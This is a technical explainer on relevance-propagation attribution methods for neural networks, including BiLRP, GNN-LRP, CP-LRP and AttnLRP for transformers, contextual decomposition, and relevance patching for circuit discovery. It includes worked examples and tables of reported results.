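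Ordinary LRP gives one score per input, but its developers have extended it to pairs and longer combinations. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP for networks that judge how similar two inputs are. Such a network turns each input into a list of features, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. BiLRP runs LRP from every feature, once for each input, and scores a pair consisting of part i of one input and part k of the other as

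R_ik = Σ_m R_i(m) · R_k(m),

where R_i(m) is the relevance that part i receives from feature m.

Suppose h1 and h2 are the features and we compare the input (2, 1) with a copy of itself. The similarity is 1 · 1 + 3 · 3 = 10. Under the basic rule, x1 and x2 receive 2 and −1 from h1, and 2 and 1 from h2. Matching x1 with x1 scores 2 · 2 + 2 · 2 = 8, matching x2 with x2 scores 2, and both mixed pairs score 0. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, the matching pairs score about 5.8 and 1.1, and each mixed pair scores about 1.6. Both sets of scores add up to 10, but whether x1 and x2 seem to interact depends on the propagation rule.

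Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network trained to count matching digits in two sequences of six, where the correct pairs are known. Scores computed with γ = 0.09 were closer to the correct pairs than those with γ = 0, which included incorrect negative scores. A small, non-zero γ worked best, but they found this by comparing settings with the correct answers, which are not available in real tasks. On video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick, BiLRP attributed part of the similarity to the corner flag, which stayed still. Researchers have since applied BiLRP to networks that compare texts, according to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025).

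*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presents GNN-LRP, which handles longer combinations. It explains graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or words joined by grammatical links. In each layer, every node takes in information from its neighbours. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, and GNN-LRP calculates how much relevance flows back along that walk. Adding up the relevance of all the walks that start at a node gives the node's ordinary LRP score.

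A group's score is the sum of the walks that stay inside it. Subtracting the scores of its two parts from the score of the whole group, as Murdoch and colleagues do, leaves the sum of the walks that pass through both parts. In one film review, walks through "didn't" and "like" showed that the network had processed the two words together, whereas a simpler model without word connections treated "like" as positive.

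Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes in the order that should raise the output fastest. For VGG-16, treated as a graph of image positions, the average output was 14.04 with GNN-LRP, 13.18 with ordinary LRP scores and 7.90 with a random order. In the same test on film reviews, GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP, with 20.23 against 20.05, though Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP "systematically the best method". By this measure, walks seem to add some information to ordinary LRP scores, but not much.

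Scoring every walk also takes a lot of computation. Under the definition in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), M nodes and L layers allow M^(L+1) walks. With 20 nodes, two layers allow 8,000 walks and five allow 64 million, although missing edges rule many of them out. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms that find the most relevant walks without scoring all of them. The search is exact for walks between neurons and approximate for walks between nodes.

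### Do different interaction scores agree?

In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) derive interactions from any attribution method, including LRP, by measuring how much one input's score changes when another input is present. The result has a direction because x1 may affect x2's score more than x2 affects x1's.

In the example network, the basic LRP rule gives x2 a score of 1 when x1 is 0 and a score of 0 when x1 is 2, so x1 changes x2's score by −1. The score of x1 is 4 with or without x2, so x2 has no effect on it. Under the positive-only rule, x2 lowers x1's score from 4 to 3 and x2's score stays at 1, so the direction reverses. The two effects add up to −1 under both rules because each rule's scores add up to the output. The direction of an interaction may therefore come from the propagation rule rather than the network.

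Baniecki and colleagues show similar disagreements for the formula x1 + x1·x2², where the second term is the interaction. A version based on Shapley values assigns half of that term to each direction. Integrated gradients assigns one third to one direction and two thirds to the other. Gradient × input assigns the whole term to one direction and twice the term to the other, for a total of three times the actual interaction. An older method that applies integrated gradients twice credits 4/9 of the term to x2 alone, although x2 has no effect without x1.

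For large language models, *SPEX* (2025) estimates interactions between inputs by removing many combinations of them and observing the output. It can handle over 1,000 inputs, but it can fail if more than a few interactions are important. One of its tests used questions whose answers require facts from several documents. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that this test compared the interactions with a flat set of words that people had marked as supporting facts. Such a set can confirm that the right words were involved, but not that the model combined them.

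In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models to perfection on artificial languages with known grammars, so they did not need human annotations. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations.

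## How is relevance propagated through a transformer?

The LRP rules described so far assume that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind almost all large language models, also multiply activations by other activations. As with the gates of an LSTM, the credit for such a product could go to either factor or to both. Researchers have proposed two main ways to divide this credit in transformers, which give different results even for a calculation with only two tokens.

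### Attention and normalization

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately, and an attention part, which moves information between tokens.

Attention starts by computing three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Each is a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, with its own learned weights. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it can draw on. It multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. The result for token i is its attention logit, ℓ_i. The softmax function turns these logits into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

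s_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k).

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight:

o = Σ_i s_i · v_i.

A layer runs several such calculations, called attention heads, side by side.

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with logits ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. The exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Each token's value is a single number, 4 for the first and 0 for the second. The output is 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 0 = 3, which LRP must propagate backward.

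Transformers also contain normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale. The common type, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their spread:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The divisor depends on the inputs, so this is not a weighted sum with fixed weights either.

### Where conservation fails

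If we treat the attention weights in the example as fixed, the basic rule gives the first value all 3 units of relevance. But we could equally treat the values as fixed, and then the first attention weight would receive all 3. Applying the rule to both factors therefore assigns 6 units instead of 3. *AttnLRP*, by Achtibat and colleagues, proves that this doubling occurs whenever the basic rule is applied to both factors of a matrix product.

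Gradient × input has a similar problem. It assigns 3 to the first value and 0.82 to the first attention logit, a total of 3.82. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, trace the surplus to the covariance between the attention logits and the vectors that the head adds up. In the example this covariance is 0.82, because the head attends more to the token with the larger value. In a full attention head the surplus is twice the covariance, because the logit is the product of a query and a key, and each receives the logit's full attribution.

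Normalization has the opposite effect. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient × input keeps only a fraction ε / (variance + ε) of the total relevance at a LayerNorm. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. This happens because doubling all the inputs also doubles their spread, so the output hardly changes. Individual inputs can still have large scores, but the positive and negative scores cancel.

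### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the troublesome factor as a constant during the backward pass. An attention head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of the token vectors x_i, with the attention weights s_ij as its fixed weights, and the basic rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i · s_ij / Σ_k x_k · s_kj) · R(y_j),

where y_j is the head's output for token j. In LayerNorm, the divisor becomes a constant too, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

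The method is easy to program in PyTorch. The user calls `detach` on the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor, so that PyTorch treats them as constants when it computes gradients, and then runs gradient × input as usual. This takes no longer than ordinary gradient × input, and usually takes less time, because the gradient calculation is simpler.

In the two-token example, CP-LRP gives all 3 units of relevance to the first value and none to the attention logits, even though the logits affect the output. If the first logit were 0 instead of ln 3, both attention weights would be 0.5 and the output would fall from 3 to 2. CP-LRP ignores this effect, so a token that matters only because its query directs attention to other tokens receives no relevance from that head. Ali et al. defend the choice by pointing to LSTMs, where giving the gates no relevance had worked well.

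They tested the method on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, digits and molecules. Starting from a blank input, they added tokens or other input elements from most to least relevant and averaged the probability of the correct class across the steps. The table shows results for four of the datasets, and higher numbers are better.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotions in tweets | MNIST digits |
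|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

The two rules together scored highest on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule. On IMDB, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient × input.

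The digits column also shows that breaking conservation can ruin the size of the scores but leave their order almost intact. On that dataset, Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the network's output and found that the two were almost anticorrelated for gradient × input, so the scores divided the output very poorly. Yet gradient × input ranked the parts of the image nearly as well as CP-LRP did (0.942 against 0.948).

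According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. Results labeled CP-LRP may therefore come from slightly different methods.

### Splitting every product

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors, so each of N factors receives 1/N. For the attention weight A_ji, which token j gives to token i, and the values V_ip, this leads to

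R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji · V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 · O_jp + ε),

where O_jp is entry p of the output for token j. The formula is the ε rule with a 2 in the denominator, and the values receive the other half through the same formula, summed over j instead of p.

The paper derives the equal split in two ways. A Taylor expansion of the product at the input itself gives every factor a term equal to the whole product, so dividing each term by the number of factors makes the shares sum to the product. The equal shares are also the Shapley values when the baseline is zero, because removing any one factor makes the product zero.

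In the two-token example, the first value and the first attention weight each receive 1.5. The second token gets nothing, since its value is 0. The relevance of the attention weight then has to pass through the softmax, for which AttnLRP uses another Taylor expansion at the input:

R(ℓ_i) = ℓ_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_k R(s_k)).

For the first logit, this gives 1.10 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5), or about 0.41. The second logit is 0, so it receives no relevance. The query and key that produced the first logit then each receive half of the 0.41.

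The remaining 1.09 units go to a constant term in the expansion, which acts like a bias. If both logits were 0, the first attention weight would still be 0.5, so two thirds of its actual value of 0.75 doesn't depend on the logits. This accounts for two thirds of the 1.5 units of relevance, or 1 unit. The other 0.09 is the error from approximating the softmax with a straight line. Achtibat et al. regard the constant term's relevance as preserved rather than lost, but it never reaches a token, so the tokens' scores no longer add up to the output.

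The table compares these results with the Shapley values for the first token's value and logit, using 0 as the blank for both.

| Method | First value | First attention logit | Constant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0.82 | none | 3.82 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | none | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | none | 3 |

AttnLRP's scores here are exactly half those from gradient × input. The halving stops the relevance from doubling at every product, but it doesn't change the ratio between the value's score and the logit's.

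The Shapley values attribute far more than half of the output to the value. AttnLRP's equal split also has a Shapley justification, but that justification uses a different blank input. It sets the attention weight to zero, which a softmax never outputs. Setting the logit to zero instead leaves an attention weight of 0.5, so the value alone produces 2 of the 3 units.

Two earlier variants of LRP force the softmax to pass on all its relevance, leaving none in the constant term. One spreads the constant term evenly over the logits, and the other passes each attention weight's relevance straight to its logit. In the example, spreading the term evenly would give the second logit a relevance of 0.54, but that logit is 0, and the next step down would have to divide by it. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both variants on the language model LLaMA 2 7B, the scores for one answer ranged from about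 −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

The softmax rule has weaknesses too, because its division of relevance among the attention logits depends on a constant that has no effect on the output. Adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the attention weights, and a bias in the keys can add such a number. The logits (0, −ln 3) therefore produce the same output as (ln 3, 0), but the rule gives the 0.41 to the second logit instead of the first. With logits of 10 + ln 3 and 10, the first receives about 4.16 and the second −3.75, though the total is still 0.41.

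The rule also passes on very little relevance when attention concentrates on one token. If the attention weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the first logit would receive only 0.09, because the softmax is almost flat there. Achtibat and colleagues point out that relevance still flows through the values then. They warn against using the rule on a standalone softmax, such as the one that converts output logits into probabilities.

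For normalization layers, AttnLRP passes relevance through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as treating the divisor as constant. It derives this rule from a Taylor expansion at zero, but expands the softmax at the actual input. The stated reason is that a softmax has a non-zero output when its input is zero and a normalization layer does not. The result depends on the choice of reference point, as in deep Taylor decomposition generally. Expanding LayerNorm at the actual input would have left only a millionth of the relevance.

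### How the two methods compare in tests

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on an image transformer, ViT-B-16, and three language models. They ran a removal test in both orders for image classification, film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia, and measured the area between the two curves. They used 3,200 images and 4,000 samples for each text dataset. For SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, they counted how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Higher is better in every column.

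| Method | ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | IMDB, LLaMA 2 7B | Wikipedia, LLaMA 2 7B | SQuAD v2, Mixtral 8x7B | SQuAD v2, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
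| CP-LRP, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers, and the version in the table also weights them by gradients.

AttnLRP has the best result in each removal test, but the reasons differ between images and text. On images, nearly all of its lead over the original CP-LRP comes from using the γ rule in the linear layers. When CP-LRP also uses that rule, the gap shrinks from 3.66 to 0.13. The gaps were similarly small on two larger image transformers. The paper recommends skipping the softmax when propagating relevance through image transformers if speed matters.

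On text, the new rules improve the results substantially, in other layers as well as in the attention heads. The feed-forward layers of LLaMA 2 also multiply two activations that depend on the input. Achtibat et al. started with CP-LRP and replaced its rules one type of layer at a time. On Wikipedia, the score rose from 7.85 to 9.49 with the new attention rules and to 10.93 with the new feed-forward rule. Mixtral has a further product, because it sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, called experts, and weights their outputs with a softmax. The accuracy on Mixtral rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules, to 0.78 with the feed-forward rule and to 0.96 with the rule for the experts. The original CP-LRP paper did not cover these extra products, so Achtibat et al. extended the method by treating one factor as constant. Some of CP-LRP's poor result on Mixtral may be due to that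 extension.

The paper acknowledges that the SQuAD columns measure plausibility, because a model may rely on more of the passage than the answer. In one example, Mixtral had to name the country where Normandy lies. AttnLRP highlighted "France" most strongly, while CP-LRP highlighted "Normandy". The model needs both words to answer the question, even though AttnLRP's heatmap looks better. A second plausibility measure is the overlap between positive scores and the correct answer. On Mixtral, the attention-suppressing method AtMan did better on this measure than AttnLRP, scoring 0.83 against 0.72.

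The removal tests replaced deleted tokens with vectors of zeros, so their results depend on that choice. LRP variants for transformers can also diverge from leave-one-out scores, as You and colleagues report. AttnLRP must also keep many activations in memory. In 2024, a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors could not run it on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with a full context of 4,096 tokens, whereas methods that only remove inputs could handle that size.

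Researchers have since used AttnLRP for more than explaining single answers. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) uses it to estimate how deep into a model a token's representation still matters when the model looks up an answer in a text, taking the layer at the 95th percentile of the token's relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's backward pass to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. It substitutes this average for the average squared gradient, but the two can rank inputs differently because an input close to zero gets little relevance even if its gradient is large. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses relevance to reduce false statements by models that process images and text.

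### Relevance for positions

Attention alone doesn't encode word order, so transformers need a separate signal for each token's position. Older models add a position vector P to the token's vector E before the first layer. Many current models, including LLaMA, use rotary encoding, which instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers overlook this signal. If the first layer receives P + E, its relevance belongs partly to the position and partly to the token. Counting only the token's part breaks conservation. They divide the relevance with the ε rule for sums:

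R(P) = P · R(P + E) / (P + E + ε).

For example, if one entry is 3 in the token's vector and 1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the token receives 1.5 and the position 0.5. In three sizes of the image transformer DeiT, positions accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total relevance.

However, whether conservation breaks depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues used the sum P + E as the input in their conservation test, so each token's score included the position's share. Their method cannot separate the two shares.

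For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's equal split, which assigns half of the relevance reaching each rotated query or key to the position and half to the token. This ratio stays the same regardless of how much the position matters for a particular prediction.

They also construct an attention layer whose output depends only on token positions, and show that existing rules give every token a score of zero, which they consider unfaithful. Zero is correct as a score for the tokens' content, because replacing one token with another would not change the layer's output. It is wrong only if the score should also include the effect of the tokens' positions.

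In removal tests, the benefit of adding positional relevance varied with the task. For LLaMA 3 8B, a score based on the probability of the correct output rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On DeiT, the method did better than AttnLRP in every comparison that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in half of those that removed the most relevant patches first.

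Part of the improvement seems to come from how the method adds up the scores. It collects positional relevance separately in each layer and keeps only the positive contributions. In a test on film reviews with LLaMA 2 7B that added the most relevant tokens first, AttnLRP scored 0.779 and the new method scored 0.796. Without the separate positive sums, the new method scored only 0.759. Because the method drops negative contributions, its final scores no longer add up to the output, even though the argument for the method began with conservation.

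### Other architectures and automatic rules

State-space models such as Mamba are an alternative to transformers that need less computation on long texts. They keep a running state, h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t, and compute the output as y_t = C_t · h_t, where A_t, B_t and C_t all depend on the input. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places where gradient × input breaks conservation and fixes them by combining the two approaches used for transformers. It treats A_t, B_t, C_t and the sigmoid factor in Mamba's activation function as constants. Where a gate multiplies the output, it splits the relevance equally between the two factors, which worked better in the paper's tests than holding one factor constant. With these changes, the scores came much closer to adding up to the output, and biases account for the remaining gap.

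The LXT library needs its own modified copy of every model it supports. DynamicLRP, the graph-based method from *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax, so it can run on any network built from them.

The main difficulty is that PyTorch's graph of operations stores only the activations needed to compute gradients. In a sum a + b, the gradient is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't keep a and b. LRP needs them, however, to divide the relevance between the two terms. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored activation. It then recalculates a and b from that activation and distributes the postponed relevance.

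Across 15 models for images, text and sound, DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs, or 99.92%. (The paper's counts for the individual models add up to 600 fewer nodes, but the percentage is the same.) Of the 25 nodes without a rule, 24 were in Mamba and belonged to one operation that splits a list of numbers.

This figure shows how widely the program can run, not whether its scores are faithful. For addition, the paper suggests dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute size. Bach and colleagues had criticized this kind of division in 2015 because it hides evidence against the output. Every transformer layer involves addition, because it adds the results of its attention and feed-forward parts to each token's vector.

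In a removal test on ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. But DynamicLRP skipped the softmax in this test and sent relevance only through the final product in each attention head, so its score doesn't show how well its softmax rule works. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, at 9.7 explanations per second compared with 6.0, but used more memory, at 1.6 gigabytes compared with 0.96.

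## Can these methods find the internal components behind a prediction?

LRP and CD can both score the components inside a network as well as its inputs. LRP calculates a relevance for every neuron it passes on its way back to the inputs, and CD can start from any activation split into two parts. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, whole feed-forward blocks or single neurons inside those blocks. Their scores indicate where in the network a prediction came from, unlike input scores, which indicate what in the text led to it.

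### Ranking the heads of a translation model

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, scored the attention heads of transformers that translate from English. The encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has 48 heads in six layers. They ran LRP from the highest logit back to an encoder layer, summed the relevance of each head's neurons and divided by the layer's total. In every layer a few heads scored far higher than the rest, and many of these had a recognizable function. Some attended to the next or previous word at least 90% of the time, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

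The researchers then removed heads from the English–Russian models. On the standard WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered translation quality by only 0.15 BLEU, from about 30. (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100.) On film subtitles, a model with four heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

Voita and colleagues used training, not LRP scores, to determine which heads to remove. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. Heads with recognizable functions were the last to be removed, which broadly agrees with the LRP ranking. But the encoder's weights kept changing as the gates closed, and surviving heads took on new functions, with some that had tracked neighbouring words beginning to track grammar too. The pruning results show that a retrained encoder can do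 without most of its heads, but they are only indirect evidence for the LRP scores. A direct test would have used those scores to decide the order of removal.

### Activation patching as the reference

Activation patching tests a component more directly. It uses two prompts, an original and a variant with a different correct answer. Researchers run the model on the original but replace one component's activation with its activation from the variant. The change in the output is the component's effect.

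In the example network, suppose the original input is (2, 1) and the variant is (1, 2). The variant changes h1 from 1 to 0 and leaves h2 at 3. Patching h1 lowers the output from 4 to 3, so its effect is −1, and patching h2 has no effect.

Patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, which is manageable for heads and blocks but not for neurons. The five main models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons. Researchers therefore use patching as the reference for checking faster methods. But like leave-one-out scores, it can miss redundant components. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, patching them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

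### When is a circuit faithful?

Component scores are often a means of finding a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. For a circuit, faithfulness has a more specific meaning than for input scores. One keeps the circuit C, replaces the activations of all other components with zeros or with their averages, and measures performance m on the task:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

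where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, and its ideal value is 0.

This tests a set of components rather than their scores, so a method can find a perfectly faithful circuit and still be wrong about how much each member contributed. The result also depends on the values that replace the omitted components. In the example network, let the circuit be h2 alone. With zeros as replacements, m(∅) is 0 and the circuit outputs 3 of the full 4, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Suppose instead that the replacements are averages over some dataset, and that h1 and h2 both average 1. Then m(∅) is 2, and the circuit outputs the full 1 + 3 = 4 because h1 is already at its average, so the circuit's faithfulness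 is 1.

### Contextual decomposition for transformers

Hsu and colleagues use CD to search for circuits of attention heads. One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI). To score a head, they split its activation into

β = activation − mean activation
γ = mean activation,

where the mean comes from similar prompts with random names. The relevant part is thus what this prompt changes about the head's usual output. CD then carries both parts forward to later heads and to the logits.

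Weighted sums use the bias-sharing rule from image networks. For a later attention head, the method first splits the queries q, keys k and values v, and then computes

β_logits = β_q · β_k / √d
β_weights = softmax(β_logits)
β_output = β_weights · β_v,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. At each step, γ is the full quantity minus β.

If the queries and keys have no relevant part, β_logits is zero for every token, so the softmax returns equal weights. In the two-token attention example, the attention weights were 0.75 and 0.25, the values were 4 and 0, and the output was 3. If only the first value is relevant, β_weights is (0.5, 0.5), β_output is 2 and the remaining 1 goes to γ. This can be defended as what the value would produce if the head attended equally to both tokens. But with 100 tokens, a head that puts all its attention on one relevant token with a value of 4 would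 have a β_output of only 0.04 and a γ of 3.96. A relevant token that receives no attention would get the same 1% weight in β_weights.

The problem is worse in the opposite case, where the queries and keys are relevant but the values are not, because β_output is then zero whatever the attention weights are. A head that influences a later head only by changing where it attends is therefore assigned no relevance for that influence. To keep the split numerically stable, Hsu and colleagues also set one of β and γ to zero when they have opposite signs, and set the other to their sum. This keeps the total correct but no longer shows that the two parts had opposite signs.

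The search for a circuit works backwards from the output:

1. Score every head by the β it sends to the output, using the task's own measure of performance.
2. Keep the highest-scoring heads and make them the new targets.
3. Score all earlier heads by the β they send to these targets.
4. Remove heads whose absence improves the circuit's performance, and repeat from step 2 until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

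For a target inside the network, the score is the total absolute size of β divided by that of γ, summed over the targets. This ratio has no sign, so a head that works against the correct answer can score as highly as one that supports it. Hsu and colleagues call this a limitation, but it also helped them find the "negative" heads in IOI, which lower the model's score for the correct name and which other methods tend to miss.

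They tested the search on IOI and two other tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. In one, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the other, a four-layer model must give the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. They measured agreement with the hand-found circuits by ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a random head from the circuit above a random head outside it. CD averaged 97% and took seconds, while ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching, often took hours. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based method, was about as fast as CD but slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks. CD still needs roughly one forward pass per head in each round of the search, so scoring every neuron this way would take a lot of computation.

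The best circuits contained 0.4% of the possible components for IOI, 5.5% for the year task and 31.3% for the Python task. The IOI figure counts each head separately at each position in the sentence. The Python figure corresponds to 10 of 32 heads, but the paper's list of ten includes one head twice. The circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 60% of the model or more. The abstract misstates this result as "80% more faithful than random circuits".

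At equal size, the hand-found circuits were more faithful than those from CD. A circuit can also have high faithfulness and still get many answers wrong, because an average can stay high while many individual answers change. On the Python task, the full model's correct answer led the best wrong one by 3.66 logits on average. The lead was 3.24 for the CD circuit and −2.10 for the model without any heads, so the circuit's faithfulness by the formula is 0.93. The full model answered every case correctly, but the circuit answered only 57% of them correctly.

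### Relevance patching

Attribution patching, an older shortcut, estimates the effects of all patches from one backward pass:

estimated effect = (variant activation − original activation) · gradient.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. This method also needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

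In a ReLU network without normalization, this changes nothing if LRP uses the basic rule, because the rule's factors equal the gradients. For example, the added neuron ReLU(4 · h1 − h2) outputs 1 at the input (2, 1). Patching h1 from 1 to 0 lowers the output to 0, an effect of −1. Both shortcuts estimate −4, because neither accounts for the ReLU switching off.

The two methods differ at other layers, such as normalization, where LRP treats the divisor as a constant. Suppose a simplified layer divides two activations, 3 and 4, by their joint length of 5, so the first output is 0.6. If a patch changes the 3 to −3, the first output becomes −0.6, a change of −1.2. The gradient estimate of this change is −0.77, while the estimate with a constant divisor is exactly −1.2, because the length has not changed. But if a patch halves both activations, the output stays at 0.6. The gradient estimate is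 then correctly 0, while the estimate with a constant divisor is −0.3. RelP should therefore do well when the two prompts produce activations of similar size, as prompts that differ only in their names probably do.

Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the variant swaps the two names. The table shows how well each shortcut correlates with activation patching, listing attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is each token's running sum, to which every attention and feed-forward block adds its output.

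| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
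| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

RelP's advantage is largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs it is usually small, and attribution patching does slightly better in GPT-2 small. Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in these tests, so the gains come from the rules for normalization, activation functions and gates. They conclude that RelP "consistently achieves strong correlations", but its correlations on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are only 0.55 to 0.62. Correlation also ignores scale, so even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that RelP predicts the size of an effect.

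They also used RelP to find circuits in Pythia-70M that match verb forms to their subjects. Some circuits consisted of neurons and others of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a small number of units that are easier to interpret. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate, and its neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful.

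### Circuits of single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller neuron circuits for the same kind of task in Llama 3.1 8B. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Much of the improvement came from scoring neuron activations before the last weighted sum in each feed-forward block, which mixes the neurons together. Earlier work had scored the block's outputs, after that sum. This change made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. Unlike Jafari and colleagues, they also held the attention weights constant.

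They then tested whether the neurons do what their descriptions suggest. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP found 257 high-scoring neurons, and the researchers picked 23 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is stronger evidence than a high score because the researchers changed the original model and saw the effect they had predicted, although they chose the neurons partly for their readable descriptions.

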